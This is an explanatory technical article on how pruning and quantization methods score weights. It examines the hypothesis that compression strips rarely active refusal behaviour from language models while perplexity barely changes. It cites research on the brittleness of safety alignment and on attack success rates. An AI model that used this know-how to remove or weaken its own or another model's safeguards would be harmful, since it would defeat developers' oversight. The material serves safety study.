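# Importance scores in pruning and quantization, and the loss of rarely used safety behaviour in language models

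## Background: making models smaller, and how models refuse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Compression makes the model smaller or faster. The two main methods are pruning, which sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Compression might damage this behaviour while leaving the model's other abilities nearly intact, because the usual methods estimate which weights matter by running a small sample of ordinary text through the model, and that text contains very little that the model would refuse.

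The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) calculated in *GPTQ* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 GB at 16 bits each, which was more than any single GPU (the chip that runs these models) could hold at the time. They cut OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, to 3 bits per weight, which reduced it to about 63 GB and let it run on one GPU instead of five.

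### What a weight does

Most weights sit in linear layers. In the LLaMA models that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, pruned, these layers hold around 99% of the total. A linear layer is a table of weights, $W$, that multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer before, $X$. Each row of $X$ is one input feature and each column is one token. The value of a feature on a given token is its activation. With two features and a single token:

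$$WX=\begin{pmatrix}0.70 & -0.22\\ 0.38 & 0.54\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.26\\ 1.46\end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the smallest weight, −0.22, to zero raises the top output from 0.26 to 0.70. The size of that change depends on both the weight and the input. If the second feature had been 0 on this token, deleting the weight would have changed nothing, and if it had been 10, the output would have risen by 2.2.

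Sun and colleagues use a neuron with two inputs to criticise magnitude pruning, an old and simple method that removes the smallest weights. A small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small input. Their method, and most others since, therefore uses the inputs to give each weight an importance score (also known as saliency), which estimates how much the model changes if that weight is removed or rounded. This is a problem for a rarely active weight, meaning one whose input feature is seldom large. If the feature stays near zero throughout the sample text, the sample holds no evidence that the weight does anything.

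### Pruning

Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero. Unstructured pruning may zero any weight anywhere, which leaves the method free to take the lowest scorers but scatters the zeros so irregularly that hardware gains little speed from them. For that reason Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, avoided it in their experiments and used the 2:4 pattern, in which at most two of every four consecutive weights may differ from zero. Sparsity is then 50%, and NVIDIA's GPUs have circuits that exploit the pattern. Structured pruning removes whole units: neurons, attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens), layers, or the parallel sub-networks known as experts. What remains is an ordinary, smaller network. (The vocabulary is not quite settled. Some papers file 2:4 under structured pruning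 and others describe it as semi-structured.)

The pattern matters even when the number of deleted weights is the same. Sun and colleagues measured mean accuracy on seven standard tasks. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, it fell from 60.0% to 54.2% when their method removed half the weights freely, and to 48.5% under the 2:4 rule. For the 65-billion-weight model, it fell from 67.0% to 66.7% under free removal and by about four points under 2:4. Part of the extra loss under 2:4 arises because, if three of four neighbouring weights score high, one of the three still has to be removed. Papers on compression call this kind of general ability utility and usually measure it, as here, by accuracy on standard tests.

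### Quantization

A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so quantization needs a way to map real weights onto sixteen codes. It uses a scale factor, or step size, $s$. In the simplest version of the formula that Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, set out, each weight $w$ becomes an integer code $q$, and the model later turns the code back into an approximate weight $\hat{w}$:

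$$q=\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-8,\,7\right),\qquad \hat{w}=s\cdot q$$

The clamp keeps codes inside the range. *AAAC* (2026), a paper on 4-bit codes, explains that in practice a short run of neighbouring weights shares one scale, which is computed from the statistics of that group. If the four weights of the example form one group, we can choose $s=0.1$ so that the largest, 0.70, gets the code 7. The codes are then 7, −2, 4 and 5, and the restored weights are 0.7, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. No weight has been removed, but small rounding errors change the layer's output from (0.26, 1.46) to (0.30, 1.40).

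If the group also held a weight of 7.0, though, the scale would have to rise to 1.0, and both −0.22 and 0.38 would round to zero. For those two weights, quantization would have the same effect as pruning. Small groups limit this damage and take only modestly more memory. Frantar and colleagues put the overhead of a separate scale for every 128 weights at roughly 0.15 bits per weight.

### Why compression usually comes after training

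A developer could prune or round a model's weights and then retrain it to repair the damage, but retraining a model with billions of weights takes an enormous amount of computation. Frantar and colleagues note that the largest models took tens to hundreds of GPU-years to train, whereas their method quantizes a model with 175 billion weights in about four GPU-hours. Their method is a form of post-training compression, which works through the finished model layer by layer and chooses pruned or rounded weights whose outputs stay close to those of the original weights.

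Closeness is measured on a calibration set, a small sample of text that supplies the activations. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, which they described as generic text. Sun and colleagues drew 128 sequences from the same source, and 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens (262,144 tokens in all) is still the default in *Frequency Matters* (2026), a paper on choosing calibration data. Williams and Aletras explain that the sample is small because more examples bring diminishing gains (the method of Sun and colleagues needs as few as eight), and that it is casually drawn because developers of these methods have generally regarded them as robust to the exact choice of text.

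Those gains, however, are in language modelling, which is usually evaluated by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were picking among eight equally likely ones. Calibration works very well by this measure. Frantar and colleagues found that plain rounding to 4 bits raised the perplexity of OPT-175B from 8.34 to 10.54, while their calibrated method raised it only to 8.37.

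Some recent models instead use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Each forward pass uses rounded weights, and the updates go to a full-precision copy. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, lists Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, as having experts quantized to 4 bits this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on another open Chinese model, describes 4-bit training of the expert weights during post-training, the late phase in which a model learns how to behave. Any refusal training in that phase can adjust to the rounding, which is not possible when a model is rounded afterwards. However, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, left quantization-aware methods out of their study because the fine-tuning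 these methods often need can itself alter safety.

### How models learn to refuse, and how often they do

Developers add refusal after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to safety-related prompts. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. The traditional result is a flat refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. An unsafe answer gets no reward, while a safe partial answer or a refusal that points to alternatives can get more than a flat refusal.

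Safety training can use few examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a little safety data greatly reduces harmful answers, and uses 200 safety examples in a training set of 2,000. *FalseReject* (2025) also mixes general and safety data at 90 to 10. Commercial developers may use different proportions from these research set-ups, but in both cases the safety examples are added after a pretraining run that can exceed twenty trillion tokens.

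Refusal is also rare in use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% for the company's open-weight Beam model, 2.7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The set excluded prompts marked as toxic, so the rates in raw traffic are probably higher. A calibration set of random web pages is an even poorer source of refusals, because web pages are not requests.

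### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share it does not decline. Despite the name, researchers report an ASR for plain harmful requests as well as for requests with an adversarial prompt (text designed to get past the refusal). Chhabra and Khalili measured an ASR of 16% on plain requests for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model before any compression, so a compressed model's ASR is hard to interpret without the original model's ASR.

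Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. It should be measured alongside the refusal of harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in its tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, leaving 18.5% without a straightforward answer.

Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Chhabra and Khalili count an attack as successful if the response lacks phrases like "I cannot" or "I am sorry". This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it makes errors that matter for compressed models. If a badly pruned model produces gibberish, the response contains no refusal phrase and is counted as a successful attack. A safe partial answer of the kind GPT-5 gives can be miscounted in the same way. Conversely, the phrase list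 in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the words "dangerous" and "illegal", so a response that gives full instructions and adds a warning can be counted as a refusal.

### The hypothesis

In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey the security of models on edge devices, which here means workstations, company servers and other local hardware with limited memory. They argue that safety makes up a tiny fraction of the training objective compared with general language modelling, and that it relies on a few specialised attention heads and internal channels. A pruning algorithm therefore treats safety pathways as "noise" or "low-importance redundancy" and removes them, while the model keeps its ability to write coherent text. Li and colleagues, largely the same team, later argue more generally that a weight's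 importance for ordinary tasks rarely matches its importance for security. They add that compression may weaken a security property, preserve it or even improve it.

The survey asserts this mechanism and does not test it; its experiments compare quantization settings. It is best read as a hypothesis with three parts:

1. Rarely active weights get low importance scores.
2. Safety behaviour, refusal above all, depends on such weights.
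3. Compression therefore removes safety behaviour, while perplexity and utility hardly move.

For the conclusion to follow from the two premises, pruning must also remove enough weights to include the ones in question, and the remaining weights must fail to compensate for the loss. The argument of Huang and colleagues also conflates small weights with rarely active ones, though a weight can be small without being rarely active, and vice versa. Magnitude pruning doesn't use inputs, so how often a weight is active doesn't affect whether it is removed. It would harm safety selectively only if the weights behind refusal happened to be small.

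If the hypothesis is right, standard tests would be poor at detecting the loss of refusals. Suppose compression turned every one of Beam's refusals on the WildChat prompts into an answer and left all other replies unchanged. An average quality score over those prompts could fall by at most 2.3 points out of 100, and the common test sets, which mostly cover everyday reasoning, would show no change. Frantar and colleagues noted a similar gap in 2022, writing that their study had focused on standard accuracy measures and calling for research into the side effects of compression, particularly bias.

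Both premises are in dispute. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a study by Borobia and colleagues in which rare internal features survived pruning better than frequent ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a half-pruned model that handles both images and text, the refusal rate was 32.5% after removing 30 supposedly safety-critical components and 32.6% after removing random ones.

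## How importance scores are calculated

The most direct way to score weights is to set each one to zero in turn, measure how much worse the model gets, and restore it. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) rejected this method as "prohibitively laborious" for a network with about 2,600 adjustable weights, and it is impractical for a model with billions. Every practical score is therefore an estimate. Some scores estimate the change in the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Other scores estimate only the change in the output of the layer that holds the weight, and the simplest score uses no data.

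### Magnitude

Magnitude pruning scores the weight that connects input feature $j$ to output $i$ by its size:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|$$

Ranking weights by absolute value requires only a sort, with no text and no need to run the model. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes the usual routine, which is to train the network, remove every weight below a threshold, and then retrain the remaining weights. Without retraining, accuracy dropped significantly.

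Ranking weights by size makes sense if all input features have similar magnitudes, an assumption *Wanda++* (2025) states explicitly. This assumption fails in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Dettmers and colleagues that, once models reach around six billion weights, a few features take values about 100 times larger than typical ones. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tried magnitude pruning on OPT-175B without retraining. The model tolerated about 10% sparsity, but at 50% its perplexity rose from 8.35 to roughly 43,000.

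### Change in the loss: Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Le Cun and colleagues wanted a score with a justification behind it, and started from a Taylor expansion. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta w_i$, the loss $E$ changes by approximately

$$\delta E\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j$$

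Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and the $h_{ij}$ are second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. Together they form a square table called the Hessian, $H$. The expansion already leaves out higher-order terms. Two more assumptions make it usable. If training has converged, the loss is at a minimum and the slopes are zero, so the first sum disappears. The third sum covers interactions between pairs of weights, and Optimal Brain Damage simply drops it. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta w_k=-w_k$, which leaves

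$$S_k=\tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

A weight scores high if it is large or if the loss curves steeply along it. The procedure is to train the network, compute the curvatures $h_{kk}$, delete some low-scoring weights, retrain and repeat. Computing the $h_{kk}$ takes about as much computation as a gradient. Le Cun and colleagues showed that each $h_{kk}$ splits into two factors, the curvature of the loss at output $i$ and the square of input $j$, averaged over the training examples, so the size of the input was part of the score from the start.

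"Optimal Brain Damage" tested its importance score on a network that read handwritten zip-code digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights by this score raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted damage matched the actual damage for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that the predictions became inaccurate, partly because interactions between weights, which the score ignores, had become important.

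Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and at the same time adjusts all the others to make up for the loss as well as they can. The score is the damage that remains after this adjustment:

$$S_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},\qquad \delta w=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q$$

The vector $e_q$ picks out column $q$ of the inverse Hessian. The entry $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is large when other weights can compensate for removing weight $q$, and a large entry lowers the score. Both earlier methods are special cases. Magnitude pruning amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, and Optimal Brain Damage assumes that $H$ is diagonal. Hassibi and Stork found strong off-diagonal terms in every problem they studied. On a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, only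 their method deleted the right weight from every starting point. After a wrong deletion by either earlier method, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. On three small benchmark problems, their method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy.

The trouble is the size of $H$. With $n$ weights it has $n^2$ entries, which for seven billion weights comes to about $5\times10^{19}$.

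### Change in one layer's output: SparseGPT

The way round this is to give up on the loss of the whole model and protect each layer separately. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, look for compressed weights $\widehat W$ that minimise the squared change in a layer's output on the calibration inputs $X$:

$$\lVert WX-\widehat WX\rVert_2^2$$

Deleting a weight in row $i$ of $W$ affects only output $i$, so weights in different rows don't interact, and each row can have its own small Hessian. This Hessian, $2XX^\top$, doesn't depend on the weights, so it is the same for every row. Its entry for features $j$ and $k$ is twice the sum, over all calibration tokens, of the product of the two activations. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, it has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. The error is also exactly quadratic and is zero before any weight is deleted, so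 Hassibi and Stork's formulas, which are approximate for the loss, are exact here for deleting one weight.

This objective does not account for what the model is for. It requires only inputs, without correct answers or a loss, and it penalizes equal changes in different outputs equally.

Even so, the exact method is too slow for large models. Once two rows have lost different weights, each needs its own inverse Hessian, and inverting one per row takes time that grows with the fourth power of the layer's width. SparseGPT gets this down to the third power by fixing the order of the work:

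1. Run the calibration text through the layer and compute $H=XX^\top$, plus a small constant on the diagonal (dampening) so that the inverse exists.
2. Take the first 128 columns of $W$, score each weight as $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$, and mark the lowest-scoring share for deletion.
3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set each marked weight to zero and correct the weights to its right in the same row.
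4. Move on to the next 128 columns, and score them using the corrected weights.

The method corrects only weights to the right, so every row needs the same sequence of inverses, and the method computes each of them once. The drawback is that weights near the right-hand end have few others left to compensate for them. The missing factor of 2 does not change the ranking. The published pseudocode also squares the denominator because it stores a factor of the inverse instead of the inverse itself.

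Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU. At 50% sparsity its perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than the original's 8.35, though they think the improvement is specific to the test set. On the OPT model with 2.7 billion weights, their method raised perplexity from 12.47 to 13.48, while magnitude pruning raised it to 265.

### Wanda: the same objective without interactions

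Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, scores a weight as its magnitude times the size of its input feature:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,\qquad \lVert X_j\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t X_{jt}^2}$$

The second factor is the L2 norm of feature $j$: square its activation on every calibration token $t$, add up the squares and take the root. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the result as finding weights that are "both large and frequently used". (A feature that is near zero on most of the sample contributes few large squares, which is how rare activation enters the score.)

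The formula follows from SparseGPT's score in two steps. First leave out the dampening. Then keep only the diagonal of $XX^\top$, whose entries are the squared norms $\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$. The inverse of a diagonal matrix is just the reciprocal of each entry, so

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2}=\big(|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)^2$$

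This is the square of Wanda's score, so it ranks the weights in the same order. Deleting $W_{ij}$ and leaving the other weights unchanged changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}X_j$, and the length of that change is the Wanda score. Wanda is therefore exact for a single deletion without compensation. It becomes inaccurate when features are correlated, because the effects of several deletions can then add up or cancel, and other weights could have been adjusted to compensate. Sun and colleagues describe their method as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that uses a layer's output instead of the loss.

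Wanda prunes the model one layer at a time, from first to last. In each layer, it computes the norms, removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row (half of them for 50% sparsity), and passes the pruned layer's activations to the next. It computes no gradients or inverses and leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Scoring the 7-billion-weight LLaMA took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 for SparseGPT, excluding the time both methods need to run the calibration text. At 50% sparsity, the two methods gave nearly the same perplexity, 7.26 for Wanda and 7.22 for SparseGPT. The original model had a perplexity of 5.68, and magnitude pruning raised it to 17.29. Adding compensation to Wanda didn't help at 50% sparsity. At 70%, it lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the model was still badly damaged.

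The choice of which weights to compare matters almost as much as the formula. Wanda compares weights within a row, which are all the weights that feed one output. When Sun and colleagues compared weights across the whole layer instead, perplexity rose from 7.26 to 7.95. They also compared weights that share an input. These weights all have the same feature norm, so Wanda, SparseGPT's score and plain magnitude rank them identically, and all three gave a perplexity of 8.86. Wanda's rankings therefore differ from magnitude's only when weights from different features are compared. This comparison is also the only step at which a rarely active feature can lose more of its weights than a frequently active one.

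### Gradients: SNIP and Fisher information

Wanda has no information about whether a layer's output matters to the model's final prediction. Gradients supply it. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, imagine a gate $c_j$ on each weight, equal to 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is gone. Closing the gates one at a time would take a separate run of the model for each weight. They instead compute how fast the loss changes as a gate begins to close, and a single forward and backward pass gives this for all the gates at once. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out why the gate can then be dropped from the formula:

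$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1}=\left|w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|$$

The score is a weight times its gradient. Lee and colleagues designed it for pruning a network before training, using around 100 examples. Training drives the average gradient towards zero, which is why Le Cun and colleagues could discard the first term of their expansion. In a trained model, a gradient averaged over many examples could therefore make almost every weight look unimportant.

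Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, who use SNIP and Wanda to look for weights behind refusals, take the absolute value for each example first and average afterwards:

$$S_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

$D$ is the calibration set, and $L(x)$ measures how badly the model predicts a given response to a given prompt. Positive and negative gradients from different examples can no longer cancel, although those from different tokens of the same response still can. Computing the scores takes a forward and a backward pass over the data, and memory for one gradient value per weight.

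Squaring the gradients also stops them from cancelling, and it has a theoretical basis. Hassibi and Stork showed that, for a well-trained network, the Hessian reduces to an average of products of gradients. When the training loss is cross-entropy, as in language models, that average is the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter. Its diagonal entries, and the score that follows when they replace $h_{kk}$ in Optimal Brain Damage, are

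$$F_{kk}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial w_k}\right)^{\!2}\right],\qquad S_k=\tfrac12\,F_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to an output. Strictly, the average runs over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the actual text of the calibration set, as people often do, gives an approximation called the empirical Fisher. Either way it takes only first derivatives. The full matrix is as unmanageable as the Hessian, so methods keep the diagonal or, like one called WoodFisher that Frantar, Singh and Alistarh describe, a series of blocks along it.

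SNIP and the Fisher score both start from the product of a weight and its gradient. SNIP averages the absolute value of this product and Fisher averages half its square, so an example with ten times the usual gradient counts ten times as much in SNIP and a hundred times as much in Fisher. Other scores combine the families. *Wanda++* describes one by Das and colleagues that adds gradients to the Wanda score. The *Wanda++* method also uses gradients, but calculates them for one region of the network at a time, which takes fewer computing resources.

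### One matrix, three rankings

Take a layer with three input features and two outputs, and a calibration set of two examples, each a single token:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.9&0.5\\-0.4&0.8&0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\0.6&0.8\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&1\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $X$ and $G$ are the two tokens. $G$ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to each output, so the loss is sensitive to the first output mainly on the second token, and to the second output mainly on the first. The feature norms are 5, 1 and 4. For SNIP, the gradient of a weight on a given token is the gradient at its output times the activation at its input. For $W_{11}$ that gives $0.2\times0.1\times3=0.06$ on the first token and $0.2\times1\times4=0.8$ on the second, an average of 0.43. The lowest score in each row is in bold:

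| Weight | Magnitude | Wanda | SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{11}=0.2$ | **0.2** | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| $W_{12}=0.9$ | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.39 |
| $W_{13}=0.5$ | 0.5 | 2.0 | **0.10** |
| $W_{21}=-0.4$ | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| $W_{22}=0.8$ | 0.8 | **0.8** | **0.27** |
| $W_{23}=0.3$ | **0.3** | 1.2 | 0.60 |

If each method removes one weight per row, the three methods choose different weights in the first row. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weight, 0.2, even though it multiplies the largest input feature. Wanda removes the largest weight, 0.9, because its input feature is weak. SNIP removes 0.5, the weight Wanda ranks highest, because its input feature is strong only on the first token, where the loss hardly depends on this output. In the second row, the loss does depend on the output at that token, and SNIP removes the same weight as Wanda.

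SparseGPT scores these weights differently because the second feature is always one fifth of the first. If we delete $W_{12}$ and raise $W_{11}$ from 0.2 to 0.38, the first output stays at 3.14 and 1.52 on the two tokens. Deleting $W_{11}$ and raising $W_{12}$ works just as well. Both weights therefore have a SparseGPT score of zero before dampening, even though Wanda gives $W_{11}$ a score of 1.0 and $W_{12}$ a score of 0.9. The other weights can't fully compensate for deleting $W_{13}$. The best possible correction reduces the squared error only from 4 to 2.56.

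### Quantization: deciding where the error goes

GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods of quantizing weights, use calibration activations to decide how to distribute rounding errors, though they do not rank weights for deletion. Quantization can therefore distort a feature more if the calibration text hardly activates it.

GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, carries Optimal Brain Surgeon over to rounding. Setting a weight to zero is one way of forcing it to a particular value, and rounding is another. With $\mathrm{quant}(w)$ for the nearest allowed value, the error and the correction to the weights not yet rounded become

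$$\varepsilon_q=\frac{(\mathrm{quant}(w_q)-w_q)^2}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}},\qquad \delta=-\frac{w_q-\mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

An earlier version from *Optimal Brain Compression* ranked weights by $\varepsilon_q$ and always rounded the one with the smallest error next. GPTQ drops the ranking and rounds the columns in the same fixed order for every row. Frantar and colleagues found that this made little difference on large layers. They attribute this to the greedy order leaving the difficult weights until the end, when few unrounded weights remain to absorb the error. The fixed order lets all rows share the same inverses. SparseGPT borrowed this part of its procedure from GPTQ.

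Suppose weights in the first row of the example can only be multiples of 0.5. Plain rounding gives (0, 1.0, 0.5), and the outputs drop from 3.14 and 1.52 to 2.6 and 0.8. GPTQ also rounds the first weight, 0.2, to zero. If dampening is negligible, it then raises the second weight from 0.9 to 1.9 to compensate, and rounds it to 2.0. The outputs are 3.2 and 1.6, much closer to the originals. But the second weight is now more than twice its original value, which is harmless only while the second feature varies with the first, as it does in the calibration text. On text where the second feature varies alone, GPTQ's output would be further off than plain rounding's.

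GPTQ's gains on ordinary text are large. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.34 to about 7,300, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.68. Researchers still compare new methods with GPTQ, as in *G²PTQ* (2026). But the order of the columns can matter. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) quantized the 7-billion-weight LLaMA to 3 bits and got a perplexity of 7.01 with plain rounding, 8.81 with GPTQ and 6.53 with a version of GPTQ that reorders the columns.

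Lin and colleagues also criticise GPTQ for fitting its corrections too closely to the calibration set. Their own method, which makes no corrections, grew out of an experiment on a 6.7-billion-weight OPT model. They rounded the weights to 3 bits but left 1% of the channels (a channel is all the weights on one input feature) at 16 bits. When they chose those channels at random or by the size of their weights, perplexity was 22 to 24, about the same as after rounding all the weights. When they chose the channels with the largest activations, it fell to 11.39, close to the original model's 10.86.

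Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects these channels by scaling. It multiplies the weights of channel $j$ by a factor $m_j$ before rounding and divides the matching activations by $m_j$ when the model runs. Without rounding, this would change nothing. With rounding, the error in those weights also gets divided by $m_j$, provided the step between allowed values stays the same. In the example, 0.2 rounds to 0, an error of 0.2. Doubled, it is 0.4, which rounds to 0.5 and counts as 0.25 once the factor of 2 has gone, an error of 0.05. (On average, doubling only halves the error, so this weight is a lucky case.)

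Scaling some channels too much harms the rest, because a scaled weight can become the largest in its group and widen the step for all its neighbours. When Lin and colleagues doubled the top 1% of channels in the OPT model, perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92. With a factor of 4 it was worse, at 12.36. AWQ therefore sets each factor from the channel's average absolute activation, $\bar x_j$, and uses one exponent per layer to control how strongly activations count:

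$$m_j=\bar x_j^{\,\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

AWQ tries 20 values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration set. It uses each feature's average size, which is easier to estimate than GPTQ's full table of how features vary together. Lin and colleagues got better perplexity with 16 calibration sequences than GPTQ did with 192. A feature that is large only occasionally has a small average, so it gets little protection.

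The table lists what each method uses. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon originally used the training set, but anyone applying their formulas after training would use a calibration set.

| Method | Score or rule | What it uses | Calibration data? | What it averages or sums over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | Weight only | No | Nothing |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac12 h_{kk}w_k^2$ | Weight and curvature of the loss | Yes, with correct outputs | Examples |
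| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$ | Weight, curvature and interactions between weights | Yes, with correct outputs | Examples |
| SparseGPT | $w_m^2/[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{mm}$ | Weight, layer inputs and how inputs move together | Yes, text only | All tokens (products of pairs of features) |
| Wanda | $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | Weight and size of its input | Yes, text only | All tokens (squared activations) |
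| SNIP, as used on language models | $\mathbb{E}\lvert w\cdot\partial L/\partial w\rvert$ | Weight and gradient | Yes, with responses to predict | Examples (absolute values) |
| Fisher | $\tfrac12F_{kk}w_k^2$ | Weight and squared gradient | Yes, with outputs to predict | Examples (squares) |
| GPTQ | Round, then correct the weights not yet rounded | Rounding error, layer inputs and how inputs move together | Yes, text only | All tokens (products of pairs of features) |
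| AWQ | Scale channel by $\bar x_j^{\,\alpha}$, then round | Average size of each input | Yes, text only | All tokens (absolute activations) |

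## Why rarely active weights can score low, and whether they are lost

The hypothesis's first premise is that rarely active weights get low importance scores. For several methods, this follows from the formula, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether compression then destroys the functions of those weights.

### How frequency enters a score

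Suppose an input feature has activation $a$ on a share $p$ of the $N$ calibration tokens and is zero on all the others. It is active on $pN$ tokens, so its L2 norm, and the Wanda score $S$ of a weight $w$ on that feature, are

$$\lVert X_j\rVert_2=\sqrt{pN\cdot a^2}=a\sqrt{pN},\qquad S=|w|\,a\sqrt{pN}$$

The score is proportional to the square root of $p$, so if a feature is active a hundredth as often, its weights get a tenth of the score. AWQ uses the mean activation to decide how strongly to protect a channel. This mean is $pa$, so it is proportional to $p$ itself.

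Take the usual sample of 262,144 tokens and two weights of 0.05 in the same row. Feature A has activation 1 on every token. Feature B has activation 20 on one token in 10,000, or about 26 tokens in the sample. The Wanda scores are

$$S_A=0.05\times1\times\sqrt{262{,}144}=25.6,\qquad S_B=0.05\times20\times\sqrt{26.2}\approx5.1$$

Wanda gives A's weight a score five times as high as B's. But on a token where B fires, B's weight adds 1.0 to the output, 20 times the 0.05 that A's adds. The two scores would be equal if B fired on 0.25% of tokens.

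| Measure | Feature A | Feature B | How it depends on $p$ | A and B are equal when B fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone (magnitude) | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not at all | Any share of tokens |
| Weight × L2 norm (Wanda) | 25.6 | 5.1 | $\sqrt p$ | 0.25% of tokens |
| Mean activation (AWQ) | 1 | 0.002 | $p$ | 5% of tokens |
| Weight × largest activation | 0.05 | 1.0 | Not at all, if B fires at least once | No share: B always scores higher |

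The last row is a real alternative. Sun and colleagues tried replacing the L2 norm with the largest activation (the L∞ norm) or the sum of absolute activations (the L1 norm). The L2 norm tended to work better, possibly because it is smoother. But they were trying to preserve general ability, so their result doesn't show which norm would best preserve a behaviour that is rare in the sample.

Wanda is right to rank B's weight below A's if the aim is to keep the total squared error on the calibration text small. Deleting A's weight causes a squared error of 0.0025 on each of 262,144 tokens, for a total of 655. Deleting B's causes a squared error of 1.0 on each of 26 tokens, for a total of 26. (These totals are the squares of the two scores.) But the total doesn't count an error more heavily when it is concentrated on a few tokens, even if those are the tokens on which the model decides whether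 to refuse.

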